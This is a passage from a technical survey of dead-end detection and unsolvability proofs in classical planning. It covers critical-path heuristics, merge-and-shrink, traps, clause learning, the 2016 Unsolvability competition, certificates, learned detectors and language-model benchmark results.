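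It proved all six test tasks unsolvable, taking between 15 milliseconds and almost five minutes. A method that selects patterns automatically did so for three, and h^*m* with values of *m* up to 5 did so for four. The planners proved only one task unsolvable. Bäckström and colleagues chose or wrote the six tasks, and they call the set small and probably biased.

Knowing which facts can't be true together, known as mutexes, can reduce the number of variables needed. In one Blocksworld task, the goal required block A to be on B and B on A. Without mutexes, the program had to check sets of six variables and ran out of memory with eight blocks. With mutexes, it needed only three variables and handled 64 blocks in about five minutes. Haslum and colleagues had already used mutexes similarly to strengthen pattern databases.

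### Merging variables without keeping distances

Stahlberg (2017) describes consistency checking as efficient only if a reasonably small set of variables proves the task unsolvable. Merge-and-shrink keeps all the variables but stores less about them. It begins with one graph for each variable, with the variable's values as nodes and actions as arrows. Merging joins two graphs into one, whose nodes are combinations of values. Shrinking then combines nodes to keep the graph small. Once the program has merged all the variables, a state is a dead end if its node has no path to a goal node.

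Hoffmann and colleagues adapted the method to produce only two values, 0 and infinity. Because it no longer has to preserve distances, it can combine more nodes. For example, if a truck can always drive back and forth between two places, anything achievable from one is also achievable from the other. The two places can therefore share a node when the heuristic only detects dead ends, whereas a heuristic that measures distance has to keep them separate. Hoffmann and colleagues proved that combining nodes in this way loses no information about solvability.

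In the fuel example, the program can merge the two jobs first. Both jobs need the same fuel, so it doesn't matter which one is done, and the four combinations shrink to three nodes: neither job done, one done and both done. Adding the fuel variable gives six nodes, and no path leads from "neither done, fuel" to a node with both jobs done. With 20 units of fuel and 21 jobs, the final graph has only 21 × 22 = 462 nodes because the program only counts the finished jobs.

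Not every task is so regular, and an exact graph can be exponentially large. The parameter *N* therefore limits the number of nodes, and *M* sets the size at which the program starts to ignore differences between nodes that concern less important actions. Combining nodes that differ can create paths that don't exist in the original task. The heuristic may then miss dead ends, but any state it gives an infinite value is still a dead end.

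Hoffmann and colleagues tested these methods on 183 unsolvable tasks, with limits of 30 minutes and 4 GB of memory. The table gives the number of tasks that each method proved unsolvable. Blind search explores every reachable state. The researchers computed h^2 only for the initial state. Of the merge-and-shrink versions without a size limit, the table shows the one that proved the most tasks unsolvable on its own.

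| Domain | Tasks | Blind search | h^max | h^2 | Consistency checking | Merge-and-shrink |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck | 25 | 10 | 21 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| 3UNSAT | 30 | 15 | 15 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Mystery | 9 | 2 | 2 | 9 | 6 | 6 |
| UnsNoMystery | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 25 |
| UnsPegsol | 24 | 24 | 24 | 0 | 0 | 24 |
| UnsRovers | 25 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 17 |
| UnsTiles | 20 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
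| UnsTPP | 25 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 9 |
| Total | 183 | 66 | 78 | 23 | 39 | 111 |

UnsNoMystery, UnsRovers and UnsTPP are versions of the scarce-resource domains of Nakhost and colleagues that provide only 50 to 90 percent of the resources a plan would need. Merge-and-shrink has its clearest advantage in these domains. It solved all 25 UnsNoMystery tasks, in which trucks have too little fuel, while h^max and h^2 solved none. In Bottleneck, all agents must cross a grid through a narrow gap, and each square becomes impassable after one visit. Once the gap is impassable, the remaining agents can't cross even in the delete relaxation, so h^max did best.

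Combining h^max with a size-limited version of merge-and-shrink raised the total to 119. Simplifying the tasks with h^2 before running the version in the table gave the same total. The order of merging variables also matters a lot. Hoffmann and colleagues compared 81 ordering rules, and the three they report in detail solved 111, 93 and 75 tasks.

These results concern tasks that are unsolvable from the start. An agent would more often need to recognize a dead end in a solvable task before entering it. Hoffmann and colleagues report only limited success with this.

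### Traps

A trap is a set of states that no action leads out of. If it contains no goal state, all its states are dead ends. In the fuel example, the states where the tank is empty and job 2 is still to be done ("empty and todo-2") form a trap, because job 2 needs fuel and no action refills the tank. This trap contains the state after job 1 but not the starting state.

Lipovetzky and colleagues' program finds traps before the search begins. It considers combinations of at most *k* facts and proceeds as follows:

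1. List all combinations that contradict the goal.
2. For each combination and each action that is compatible with it, work out which facts must be true after the action.
3. If those facts include no combination that is still on the list, remove the original combination.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the list stops changing.

Every state that satisfies at least one of the remaining combinations is a dead end. For *k* = 1, the list for the fuel example starts with "todo-1" and "todo-2". Doing job 1 removes "todo-1" without guaranteeing "todo-2", so the program discards "todo-1". It discards "todo-2" for the same reason, which leaves the list empty.

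For *k* = 2, three combinations remain:

- empty and todo-1
- empty and todo-2
- todo-1 and todo-2

No action is applicable in the first two combinations. From the third, each job leads to one of the first two. The starting state satisfies the third combination, so the trap shows that this state is a dead end.

Finding traps takes time exponential in *k*, but the program does this only once, and testing a state against the result is fast. Lipovetzky and colleagues expanded 10,000 states in each task and counted how many of the newly generated states each method discarded as dead ends. These are the averages for each domain:

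| Domain | h^1 | Traps, *k* = 1 | h^2 | Traps, *k* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airport | 640 | 195 | 683 | 665 |
| Floortile | 7,278 | 6,295 | 7,777 | 9,549 |
| Mystery | 921 | 2,399 | 3,378 | 2,526 |
| ParcPrinter | 5,874 | 8,695 | 8,154 | 9,155 |
| PegSol | 461 | 0 | 1,155 | 0 |
| Sokoban | 2,681 | 2,472 | 2,776 | 2,683 |
| Trucks | 18,663 | 18,650 | 18,688 | 18,663 |
| Woodworking | 299,820 | 299,820 | out of time | out of time |

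Traps with *k* = 1 often discarded nearly as many states as h^1, and sometimes more, in much less time. In Woodworking both methods discarded the same number, but traps took 20 seconds and h^1 took 2,297. Traps with *k* = 2 were faster than h^2 in six of the seven domains where both finished. The exception was Airport, where traps took 482 seconds and h^2 took 153. In PegSol, a version of peg solitaire, the program found no traps.

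Discarding these states also helped planners find plans. Breadth-first search solved 51 of 210 tasks without traps and 70 with them, for either value of *k*. In Floortile, where robots paint floor tiles and can block their own way, it solved eight tasks with *k* = 2 and none otherwise. A much stronger planner solved 73 tasks without traps and 86 with *k* = 1, but only 76 with *k* = 2, partly because finding the larger traps took a long time.

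### Which dead ends each method misses

As in the experiments with Contingent-FF, the delete relaxation detects permanent losses but misses conflicts between things that can each be achieved alone but not together. Pattern databases and consistency checking can find such conflicts if they involve few variables, however large the rest of the task is.

Neither approach detects every dead end that the other does. Bäckström and colleagues describe a task with *n* variables arranged in a ring, all initially false. Each action makes one variable true but requires the previous one to be true, and the goal is to make one of them true. No action is applicable at the start, so h^1 is infinite. Consistency checking fails to detect that the task is unsolvable for every *k* below *n*, because leaving out any variable removes the precondition of the action that depended on it, and that action can then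 make the others applicable in turn.

The fuel example shows the opposite difficulty when there are *n* units of fuel and *n* + 1 jobs. Any *n* of the jobs can be done, but not all *n* + 1, so a method that considers too few facts at once does not detect the dead end.

| Method | One unit, two jobs | *n* units, *n* + 1 jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Delete relaxation | Misses the starting state | Misses every state with fuel left |
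| h^*m* | *m* = 2 | *m* = *n* + 1 |
| Pattern databases, consistency checking | 3 variables | *n* + 2 variables |
| Traps | *k* = 2 | *k* = *n* + 1 |
| Merge-and-shrink | 6 nodes | (*n* + 1)(*n* + 2) nodes |

This explains why h^2 can prove the small example unsolvable but fail on all 25 UnsNoMystery tasks. Merge-and-shrink can handle larger numbers here because the jobs are interchangeable. The 3UNSAT tasks, which encode logical formulas that no assignment satisfies, have no such regularity, and merge-and-shrink solved the same number of them as blind search.

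Each of the adjustable methods can detect every dead end if its parameter is raised far enough, but the time or memory required then grows exponentially in the worst case. With a fixed parameter, the methods take polynomial time, so they must miss some dead ends unless P = PSPACE, because recognizing dead ends is PSPACE-complete. Bäckström and colleagues also showed that a cleverer way of checking all sets of size *k* is unlikely to help much, because under a standard assumption of complexity theory, the exponent in any algorithm's running time for this problem must grow with *k*. A planner can instead refine its detector whenever it runs into a dead end that the detector missed, as Steinmetz and Hoffmann (2016) proposed.

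## Learning from dead ends during search and proving tasks unsolvable

If a planner explores everything reachable from a state without finding the goal, it has proved that the state is a dead end. Most planners use this proof only to avoid revisiting the same states. But if the planner's dead-end detector missed this dead end, it will probably miss similar ones elsewhere in the same search. In *Towards Clause-Learning State Space Search*, Steinmetz and Hoffmann (2016) instead have the planner identify why the search failed and extend its detector accordingly. They took the idea from SAT solvers, programs that look for truth values that satisfy a logical formula and record the reason for each failed attempt.

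### Refining a detector

The planner first checks whether it has explored every state reachable from a given state, apart from those the detector has ruled out. If it has, and none of them is a goal state, they are all dead ends. Labeling a state a dead end only once all its successors have that label would miss dead ends that lead to each other, because neither could be labeled before the other.

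The detector is a variant of the critical-path heuristic h^*m*. It uses a collection *C* that can contain any sets of facts, instead of all sets of up to *m* facts. At the start, *C* contains only single facts, so the detector recognizes the same dead ends as h^1.

Steinmetz and Hoffmann illustrate the method with a truck at A that has two units of fuel. Roads connect A with B and A with C, and each drive uses one unit. Package 1 has to go from B to C, and package 2 from C to B. That would take five drives, so there is no plan. The search goes as follows:

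1. The truck drives to B, which leaves one unit. The detector does not recognize this state as a dead end.
2. At B, the truck can load package 1 or drive back to A. Driving back empties the tank, and the detector recognizes the result as a dead end.
3. After loading, the truck can unload again, which leads back to the previous state, or drive to A, which again empties the tank.

The two states at B, with and without the package on board, lead only to each other and to recognized dead ends. The search has now shown that both are dead ends, although the detector recognizes neither.

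To refine the detector, the program works backwards from the goal. Package 1 can reach C only if the truck does, and the truck has to come from A with fuel in the tank. The detector finds no problem because it checks facts separately, and the truck can get to A and has one unit of fuel now. The program therefore adds the pair "truck at A, one unit of fuel" to the set *C*. To arrive at A with one unit, the truck would have to leave B with two, but it has only one. The pair gets the value infinity, and so does the goal.

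The same pair rules out the other half of the search, in which the truck drives to C first. It would then have to bring package 2 to B, which would also require it to be at A with one unit left. The planner discards this state without exploring it, which completes the proof that the task is unsolvable.

The program could always make the detector recognize a dead end by adding the whole goal and everything it requires, but this would amount to a complete backward search. To find small sets, it examines the recognized dead ends next to the newly proved ones. In the example, these are the states at A with an empty tank, where "one unit of fuel" can no longer become true. That fact is still true at B and can't by itself explain why the states there are dead ends, so the program combines it with "truck at A", which is false at B.

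### Extracting a clause

Evaluating the detector on every state becomes slow as *C* grows, so the program also derives a faster test. It starts with the statement that at least one of the facts now false must be true, which is useless because almost every other state satisfies it. It then tries to remove facts from the statement one at a time. A fact can go if the detector still returns infinity when that fact is added to the state. For the truck at B with package 1 on board, this leaves the clause

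truck at A, or truck at C, or two units of fuel, or package 1 at C.

Every state that violates this clause is a dead end, wherever package 2 is. The negation of the clause is a nogood, a condition that only dead ends satisfy. The clause also rules out the state in which package 1 is still at B, but not the state with the truck at C, for which the planner needs the refined detector. In principle, a single nogood computed before the search could replace a critical-path detector, but *Critical-Path Dead-End Detection versus NoGoods* describes this as mostly of theoretical interest because the formula is so large.

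### Results with limited resources

Steinmetz and Hoffmann tested the method on the scarce-resource tasks of Nakhost and colleagues, with supplies between 0.5 and 1.4 times the minimum needed. They ran the same depth-first search with and without learning. The planner learns only from states it has already finished exploring, so any reduction in search must come from generalization. The table gives the number of tasks solved within 30 minutes and 4 GB. A task counts as solved if the planner finds a plan or proves that none exists. "Greedy search" uses the FF heuristic, and "merge-and-shrink" adds a detector with no size limit to the greedy search.

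| Domain | Supply | Tasks | Greedy search | Merge-and-shrink | Depth-first, no learning | Depth-first, learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NoMystery | too small | 150 | 52 | 149 | 52 | 129 |
| NoMystery | sufficient | 150 | 77 | 102 | 0 | 55 |
| Rovers | too small | 150 | 7 | 128 | 7 | 136 |
| Rovers | sufficient | 150 | 6 | 19 | 5 | 72 |
| TPP | too small | 25 | 5 | 16 | 7 | 12 |
| TPP | sufficient | 25 | 15 | 0 | 10 | 13 |

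The Rovers tasks with a sufficient energy supply are the most relevant to an agent, because they are solvable but difficult to solve without wasting energy. Learning raised the number solved from 5 to 72, while merge-and-shrink solved 19. On tasks that the depth-first search solved both with and without learning, learning reduced the number of states by a geometric mean factor of 412 in NoMystery, 681 in Rovers and 34 in TPP. In most other domains, learning often reduced the search substantially too, but took more time than it saved.

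### Learned traps

Whenever the critical-path detector recognizes a state as a dead end, it also recognizes every state reachable from there. To learn one new dead end, it must therefore learn every dead end reachable from it, even if the planner also uses another detector that already recognizes them. In *Search and Learn* (2017), Steinmetz and Hoffmann avoid this duplication by relaxing the definition of a trap so that actions may lead out of it, provided that they lead to dead ends the other detector recognizes.

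In the example with two jobs and one unit of fuel, an ordinary trap needed three combinations of facts to cover the starting state. The delete relaxation already detects states with an empty tank and a job remaining as dead ends, so the relaxed trap needs only the combination "todo-1 and todo-2".

The planner can learn this trap after exploring the starting state. It begins with one variable whose value contradicts the goal, such as "todo-1". That alone isn't enough, because if job 2 were already done, doing job 1 would achieve the goal. If the planner adds "todo-2", doing either job leads to an empty tank with the other job unfinished. The delete relaxation is enough to detect this dead end, so the planner stops. In larger tasks, such shortened descriptions can also cover states the planner hasn't visited.

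Steinmetz and Hoffmann combined learned traps with several detectors. The next table shows how many tasks each combination proved unsolvable, out of 325 resource-limited tasks and 327 from the 2016 competition described below. State equations are a test that compares how often a plan would have to make each fact true with how often it would have to make that fact false.

| Other detector | Resource-limited, alone | Resource-limited, with traps | Competition, alone | Competition, with traps |
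|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34 | 304 | 131 | 129 |
| h^1 | 66 | 302 | 132 | 138 |
| h^2 | 158 | 254 | 123 | 131 |
| Merge-and-shrink, limited size | 258 | 257 | 134 | 106 |
| Pattern databases | 262 | 321 | 166 | 155 |
| State equations | 18 | 262 | 213 | 225 |

Learning helped greatly on the resource-limited tasks but very little on the competition tasks, where it sometimes made performance worse. In peg solitaire, the traps didn't generalize at all, so the time spent learning them was wasted. Lipovetzky and colleagues' method of computing traps before the search proved only 37 of the resource-limited tasks unsolvable with combinations of up to two facts. Learning during the search helps because the planner can use larger combinations without listing all of them.

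### The 2016 competition

Planning competitions had traditionally rewarded planners for finding plans. Muise and Lipovetzky (2015), in *Unplannability IPC Track*, proposed a contest in proving that no plan exists, modelled on a similar track for SAT solvers. This led to the Unsolvability International Planning Competition of 2016. Each planner had 30 minutes and 8 GB of memory per task to answer "solvable", "unsolvable" or "unknown", and scored only for correctly identifying unsolvable tasks. The organizers included solvable tasks to discourage guessing, and disqualified a planner from the whole domain if it called one of these unsolvable.

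The 15 domains included peg solitaire, sliding tiles, Tetris, Bottleneck and versions of NoMystery, Rovers and TPP. The entrants took very different approaches:

- Haslum, in *Adapting h++ for Proving Plan Non-Existence*, repeatedly strengthens the delete relaxation until it has no plan either.
- Reachlunch, by Balyo and Suda, tries a simple depth-first search and then a method from hardware verification.
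- Torralba, in *SymPA*, adapts a planner that searches through whole sets of states at once.
- Torralba, Hoffmann and Kissmann, in *MS-Unsat and SimulationDominance*, use merge-and-shrink, in some versions without any search.

The winner was Aidos, a portfolio that runs several methods one after another. Each of the three versions entered in the competition proved more tasks unsolvable than any other competitor, according to the code release *Fast Downward Aidos* (2020). *Fast Downward Aidos* (Seipp, Pommerening and colleagues, 2016) describes its three main components. A dead-end pattern database stores only the entries of ordinary pattern databases that prove a dead end. Resource detection looks for a variable that can change only a limited number of times, such as a fuel level. Dead-end potentials assign weights to facts or pairs of facts, and a state's potential is the sum of the weights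 that apply. A state is a dead end if its potential is higher than that of every goal state and no action can lower the potential.

A puzzle among the team's own test domains shows how potentials work. Pebbles start on the squares (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) of an *n* × *n* board, and the goal is to clear these squares. A move removes a pebble from (*x*, *y*) and puts one on (*x* + 1, *y*) and one on (*x*, *y* + 1), both of which must be empty. A pebble on (*x*, *y*) is given the weight 2^−(*x* + *y*). Each new pebble weighs half as much as the one removed, so moves never change the total weight, which starts at 1 + ½ + ½ = 2. Pebbles on every square would weigh (2 − 2^(1 − *n*))² in total, which is less than 4. The three starting squares account for 2 of this, so the other squares can hold less than 2. The goal is therefore unreachable on a board of any size, and the proof requires no search.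 Aidos finds suitable weights by linear programming.

After the competition, Seipp and colleagues ran the components separately on the same hardware, using 455 tasks, roughly three quarters of them unsolvable. The table shows how many tasks each program solved, with and without first using h^2 to remove actions that can never be applied.

| Program | With h^2 | Without h^2 |
|---|---|---|
| Aidos 1 | 263 | 243 |
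| Dead-end potentials | 234 | 200 |
| Dead-end pattern database | 195 | 173 |
| Breadth-first search without a heuristic | 174 | 137 |
| Resource detection | 34 | 48 |

Dead-end potentials contributed most. In six domains, they recognized the initial state of every unsolvable task as a dead end, although two of these domains required the h^2 step. Pattern databases mattered most in the domains with limited resources, and resource detection gave no advantage over them. Exploring every reachable state was enough for 174 tasks, so a large part of the winning score didn't depend on sophisticated detection.

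Choosing different tasks for a competition can reverse the ranking of the planners. In Steinmetz and Hoffmann's experiments, state equations alone proved 213 of the 327 competition tasks unsolvable, but only 18 of the 325 resource-limited ones. Their 2016 learning method proved 118 of the competition tasks and 288 of the resource-limited ones unsolvable. They also ran a version of Aidos with resource detection and one of its pruning techniques turned off. It proved 259 of the competition tasks unsolvable, compared with 236 for the original, and most of the difference came from one domain.

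As in the tests by Hoffmann and colleagues, every task that earned points was unsolvable from the start, so the scores don't measure how well a planner would keep an agent out of dead ends.

### Certificates of unsolvability

Disqualifying planners for false answers works only if the organizers know which tasks have plans. In ordinary use nobody may know, and a planner with a bug could report that a solvable task is unsolvable. A plan is easy to check by carrying out its actions in the model. *Unsolvability Certificates for Classical Planning* (Eriksson, Röger and Helmert, 2017) introduces certificates that planners can produce for unsolvable tasks and a separate program can verify. The certificate describes a set of states that forms an ordinary trap around the initial state. The verifier checks that this set contains the initial state, contains no goal state, and is inductive, meaning that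 no action leads out of it. Every unsolvable task has such a certificate, because the set of all reachable states has these properties.

For the task with two jobs and one unit of fuel, the certificate can be the set of states in which at most one of the facts "fuel", "done-1" and "done-2" is true. At the start, only "fuel" is true, while the goal requires both jobs to be done. Each job needs fuel, so if a job is possible, "fuel" must be the one true fact. Doing the job deletes "fuel" and adds one "done" fact, so exactly one of the three is still true.

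The verifier works with a logical formula instead of a list of the states in the set. Here the formula consists of three conditions, which together rule out any two of these facts being true at once. Checking arbitrary formulas could take exponential time, so Eriksson and colleagues use restricted kinds for which all three checks take polynomial time. One kind allows conditions on at most two facts each, which is enough for this example.

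If a planner discards states during search, its unsolvability certificate must justify discarding them. *Inductive Certificates of Unsolvability for Domain-Independent Planning*, by Eriksson, Röger and Helmert, gives an example from Sokoban in which a box must reach a goal square away from the outer walls. Once the box is against the upper wall, the player can slide it along the wall but never pull it away, so the states with the box there form an inductive set. The same holds for the lower wall. The certificate combines these two sets with the individual states that the planner explored.

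Eriksson and colleagues added certificates to the planner Fast Downward and tested it on 702 unsolvable tasks. The planner had 30 minutes per task and the verifier had four hours, each with 2 GB of memory.

| Heuristic | Proved unsolvable without certificates | Certificate produced | Certificate verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| h^max | 212 | 136 | 123 |
| Merge-and-shrink | 223 | 191 | 155 |

With h^max, 58 percent of the original results received a verified certificate, and with merge-and-shrink, 70 percent did. The rest failed because the programs ran out of time or memory, and the verifier found no invalid certificates. Producing a certificate usually slowed the planner only moderately. Certification is therefore feasible, and it might take less time and memory than these first implementations needed, since they had not been optimized much.

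All the sets in one of these combined certificates must use the same kind of formula, which is a problem for planners that use several heuristics. *A Proof System for Unsolvable Planning Tasks* (Eriksson et al., 2018) replaces the single certificate with a proof. The verifier checks basic statements about sets of states, and the proof combines them by fixed rules to show that the task is unsolvable. The accompanying software can also produce proofs for Steinmetz and Hoffmann's refined critical-path detector.

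### Certification in 2025 and 2026

Recent work extends certificates to more kinds of answers and tasks. Dold and colleagues (2025) describe sets of pairs, each consisting of a state and the cost of reaching it. Their certificates can prove that no plan costs less than a given amount, and therefore that a plan with that cost is optimal. They express the proofs as linear inequalities over yes-or-no variables, for which a formally verified checker exists. SAT competitions already require proofs of unsatisfiability, but planning researchers' interest in certification is quite recent, according to Dold and colleagues.

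The verifier can also have bugs. In their tutorial *Certified Unsolvability in Classical Planning*, Eriksson, Röger and Helmert recommend proving it correct with a theorem prover. *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems* (2025) does this for tasks whose actions take time and can overlap. A verified program translates the task into a network of automata with clocks, a fast unverified program analyses the network, and a verified checker confirms the result. Only the translation and the final check have to be trusted, so a bug in the fast program can't lead to a false proof.

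Certificates for classical planning usually start from the ground task, so they don't reveal mistakes made in producing it from PDDL. *Towards a Certifying Grounder* (2026) addresses that step. None of these methods checks whether the PDDL describes the real system correctly.

An unsolvability proof can also be the desired result. If the goal describes damage, such as the loss of every copy of a file, the proof guarantees that no sequence of actions in the model can cause it. *Planning Task Shielding* (2026) detects and repairs flaws in planning tasks by making the tasks unsolvable. However, a certificate may do little to help a person understand what went wrong. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) calls explaining unsolvability a largely open problem and proposes identifying waypoints that every plan would have to reach. In the truck example, the explanation could be that any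 plan would need the truck to be at A with one unit of fuel after collecting the first package.

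## Learning dead-end detectors that work on larger problems

A trap learned during a search applies only to the task being searched. If the next task has one more package, the planner must learn its traps again, even if the dead ends have the same cause. People who know a domain can often state the cause once for all tasks. In the Spanner domain, a worker walks along a one-way corridor to a gate with loose nuts. Spanners lie along the way, and each can tighten only one nut. However long the corridor is, the worker is in a dead end exactly when there are fewer unused spanners, in hand or ahead, than loose nuts. Ståhlberg and colleagues wrote a program that learns such descriptions from a few small tasks.

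### From small state spaces to a formula

The program first explores every reachable state of each small task and labels it as solvable or a dead end. Ståhlberg and colleagues used 13 to 41 training tasks per domain, all small enough to explore within 30 minutes using 4 GB of memory, and sampled up to 10,000 states from them. They kept only the dead ends that a single action can reach from a solvable state, because a planner needs to recognize these.

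Next, the program builds features that make sense in tasks of any size. It builds them with description logic, a notation for sets of objects and relations between them. The domain's predicates provide simple sets, such as the loose nuts. The program combines these into more complicated ones, such as the objects at places from which a path leads to the worker. A feature tests whether a set is not empty, whether two sets are equally large or whether one is larger than another. The program generated about 41,000 to 83,000 features per domain.

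For Spanner, it learned a formula with a single feature. A state is a dead end if

loose nuts + spanners left behind > usable spanners.

"Usable" means not yet used, so it includes the spanners left behind. Suppose there are three loose nuts and five unused spanners, two of them behind the worker. Then 3 + 2 = 5, which is not more than 5, and the task is still solvable. If the worker leaves another spanner behind, the left side becomes 6 and the formula correctly classifies the state as a dead end.

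Ståhlberg and colleagues compared three ways of choosing a formula:

- The perfect learner looks for the simplest set of features that separates every dead end in the training data from every solvable state.
- The safe learner takes one dead end at a time and looks for the simplest combination of features that holds there and in no solvable training state. It joins these combinations with "or", and skips dead ends for which it finds none.
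- The decision tree picks one feature after another, choosing whichever best splits the remaining states. It takes seconds instead of minutes or hours, but may misclassify even training states.

The perfect learner produced a formula in only three of the six domains within five hours. The table compares the other two learners with the critical-path heuristic h^2 on 500 solvable states and up to 500 dead ends from new tasks. "Found" is the share of dead ends recognized. "False alarms" is the share of solvable states wrongly called dead ends, calculated from the published precision and recall.

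| Domain | h^2: found | Safe learner: found | Safe learner: false alarms | Decision tree: found | Decision tree: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barman | 100% | 36% | 1% | 99% | 3% |
| Childsnack | 94% | 100% | 0% | 98% | 10% |
| Hiking | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| NoMystery | 91% | 12% | 2% | 92% | 50% |
| Spanner | 13% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Woodworking | 100% | 100% | 2% | 100% | 2% |

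Learning made a big difference only in Spanner. In the other domains, h^2 found at least 91 percent of the dead ends, and it never labels a solvable state a dead end. A learned formula is much faster to evaluate, though, which matters in large tasks. Learning did poorly in NoMystery partly because the program ignored predicates with three arguments, including the one that gives the fuel needed for each road.

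### False alarms and misses

If a planner discards every state that its test classifies as a dead end, one false alarm can eliminate the only plan, while a missed dead end just wastes time. An agent that is already acting may be unable to recover from a missed dead end, whereas a false alarm makes it avoid something harmless.

Even a low rate of false alarms can be a problem when dead ends are rare. The published precision would carry over only if at least half of the test states in most of these domains were dead ends. Suppose that 1 percent of the states a planner reaches are dead ends, and that the detector finds all of them but also flags 2 percent of the solvable states, as in Woodworking. Out of 10,000 states, it flags 100 dead ends and 198 solvable states, so about two thirds of its warnings are wrong.

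One remedy is to postpone the flagged states instead of discarding them. Musayev, in *Combining Policies and Heuristics for Classical Planning*, sorts the states waiting to be explored first by whether a test flags them as unsolvable and only then by their heuristic value. A flagged state with value 7 is explored after an unflagged one with value 10. A false alarm then delays the planner but can't make it miss a plan.

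New test tasks can reveal errors but can't rule them out. The perfect learner's formula for Woodworking made no mistakes on the training states, yet it raised false alarms on the new ones. Even if a formula raises no false alarms on 500 independently sampled solvable states, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 0.6 percent (with 95 percent confidence), and a search may examine millions of states. The test tasks also had to be small, because the program had to explore them completely to determine the right answers. The table therefore doesn't measure how well the formulas work on large tasks.

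The Spanner formula is short enough to prove by hand for tasks of every size. If the worker has enough spanners, counting those already carried and those still ahead, the worker can collect them all, walk to the gate and tighten every nut. If there are too few, some nut must stay loose, because each nut needs its own spanner and the worker can't turn back. The formula for Hiking is just as simple, since a state is a dead end exactly when no hiker is at a place with a car.

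Such proofs depend on assumptions about the tasks. If the corridor in Spanner allowed walking in both directions, the formula would count every spanner on the floor as left behind, including those ahead of the worker, and misclassify many solvable states as dead ends. The PDDL domain file allows such tasks.

### Policies with learned constraints

Hofmann and Geffner (2024), in *Learning Generalized Policies for Fully Observable Non-Deterministic Planning Domains*, learn a policy for a whole FOND domain, where actions can have several possible outcomes. The policy consists of rules that describe useful steps and constraints that describe states to avoid. It allows an action if at least one possible outcome matches a rule and none satisfies a constraint.

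In this setting, a state is a dead end if no policy is sure to reach the goal eventually, assuming that an action repeated often enough has each of its outcomes. The labelling algorithm for small tasks works as follows:

1. Mark every state from which no path leads to the goal.
2. Remove every action that has a marked state among its possible outcomes.
3. Mark every state from which no path leads to the goal using only the remaining actions.
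4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes.

In the Islands domain, a person has to get from one island to another by swimming, which risks drowning, or by crossing a bridge that monkeys may block. The algorithm first marks the states in which the person has drowned and then removes swimming. Without the bridge, no path would be left, so the algorithm would also mark the starting state. A search that could choose the outcome of each action would classify that state as solvable, because the person might survive the swim.

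A solver then chooses the simplest features that separate dead ends from solvable states, goal states from other states, and useful steps from the rest. The learner starts with the smallest task. Whenever its policy fails on the next larger one, it adds that task to the training set and learns again.

The policy for Acrobatics, a domain in which an acrobat has to reach the far end of a beam, shows the result. She can walk along the beam, which may end in a harmless fall, or jump over a segment, which may end in a broken leg. The only ladder is at the near end. The learned policy has these parts:

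- On the beam with an unbroken leg, get closer to the far end.
- On the ground with an unbroken leg, climb the ladder or move away from the far end, toward the ladder.
- Never take an action that could leave her on the ground with a broken leg.

The constraint rules out jumping but not walking. Hofmann and Geffner prove the policy correct for beams of any length by showing three things. The policy never enters a dead end, because the constraint covers every dead end that one action can reach from a solvable state. It allows at least one action in every solvable state that isn't a goal. And every action it allows has at least one outcome that makes progress, meaning getting closer to the ladder, onto the beam or closer to the beam's far end. They prove similar results for Doors, Islands and a version of Blocksworld. The proof for Islands assumes that the monkeys' drop location is at the start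 of the bridge, as it is in all the test tasks.

The learned policies solved all tasks in 7 of 12 domains, including tasks much larger than those used for training. In Doors, for example, the training tasks had at most 7 objects and the largest test task had 33. But the policies for four of these seven domains contain no constraints, so only Acrobatics, Doors and Islands tested whether the method learns to avoid dead ends.

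Hofmann and Geffner also tried constraints on steps, which compare the state before an action with the state after it. These raised the number of fully solved domains to nine. In Tireworld, where a car may get a flat tire on the way, the number of solved tasks rose from 7 to all 980. In Triangle Tireworld, policies learned from tasks with at most 15 objects solved tasks with up to 231. In the remaining three domains, the learning problem became too large for the solver.

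Outside the domains with proofs, "solved" means that the policy succeeded in ten simulated runs with random outcomes, which could miss a rare failure.

Unlike a test that prunes a search, the constraints must cover every dead end the policy could enter, but they may exclude some solvable states as long as the policy can still reach the goal. This guarantee is more useful to an agent than the one a pruning test gives.

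### Neural networks

Both of these methods have to generate a large pool of features and then choose among them, whereas neural networks learn their own features. A graph neural network treats a state as a graph of objects connected by facts, and repeatedly updates each object's values from those of its neighbors. It uses the same weights for every object, so one network can process tasks of any size. An action schema network similarly shares weights among all ground actions of the same schema.

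A graph network with a fixed number of updates can pass information only a fixed number of steps through the graph. It therefore can't in general tell whether a spanner lies behind the worker in an arbitrarily long corridor, unless somebody adds that relation to the state. Hofmann and Geffner note that deep learning scales better than their method, but that nobody can show that the resulting policies are correct.

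Errors also become more frequent as tasks grow. This happened with the graph-network policy in *Generalized Planning With Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which then tried to correct its mistakes. Giving the network some previous states as well as the current one reduced this back-and-forth. Correcting mistakes works in Blocksworld, where one can always put a block back, but not in the Spanner domain, where the worker cannot go back for a needed spanner.

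Training data can also leave out dead ends. In *What Matters in Hierarchical Search for Combinatorial Reasoning Problems?*, Zawalski, Góral and colleagues (2024) used about 500,000 successful solutions per puzzle to train networks to estimate the distance to the goal. Every state on a successful solution is solvable, so the training data contained no dead ends. Zawalski and colleagues found that dead ends are one of the conditions that favor searching through subgoals several steps apart over searching one action at a time. Subgoal search also handled random errors added to the distance estimates much better.

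### Asking language models what is reachable

One could also describe a state to a language model and ask whether something is still possible. In one type of question from the planning benchmark *ACPBench Hard*, the model must name an action that can never become applicable from the current state onward. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested open-weight models with up to 27 billion parameters on the benchmark's questions.

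The scores depended heavily on the form of the question. With step-by-step reasoning, the models answered 63 percent of yes-or-no questions about reachable actions correctly, compared with 50 percent for guessing. When they had to name an unreachable action, they succeeded less than 3 percent of the time. For facts, they scored 77 percent on yes-or-no questions and 29 percent when they had to name an unreachable one. In the earlier *ACPBench* (2024), which offered only yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, reachable actions were among the hardest topics.

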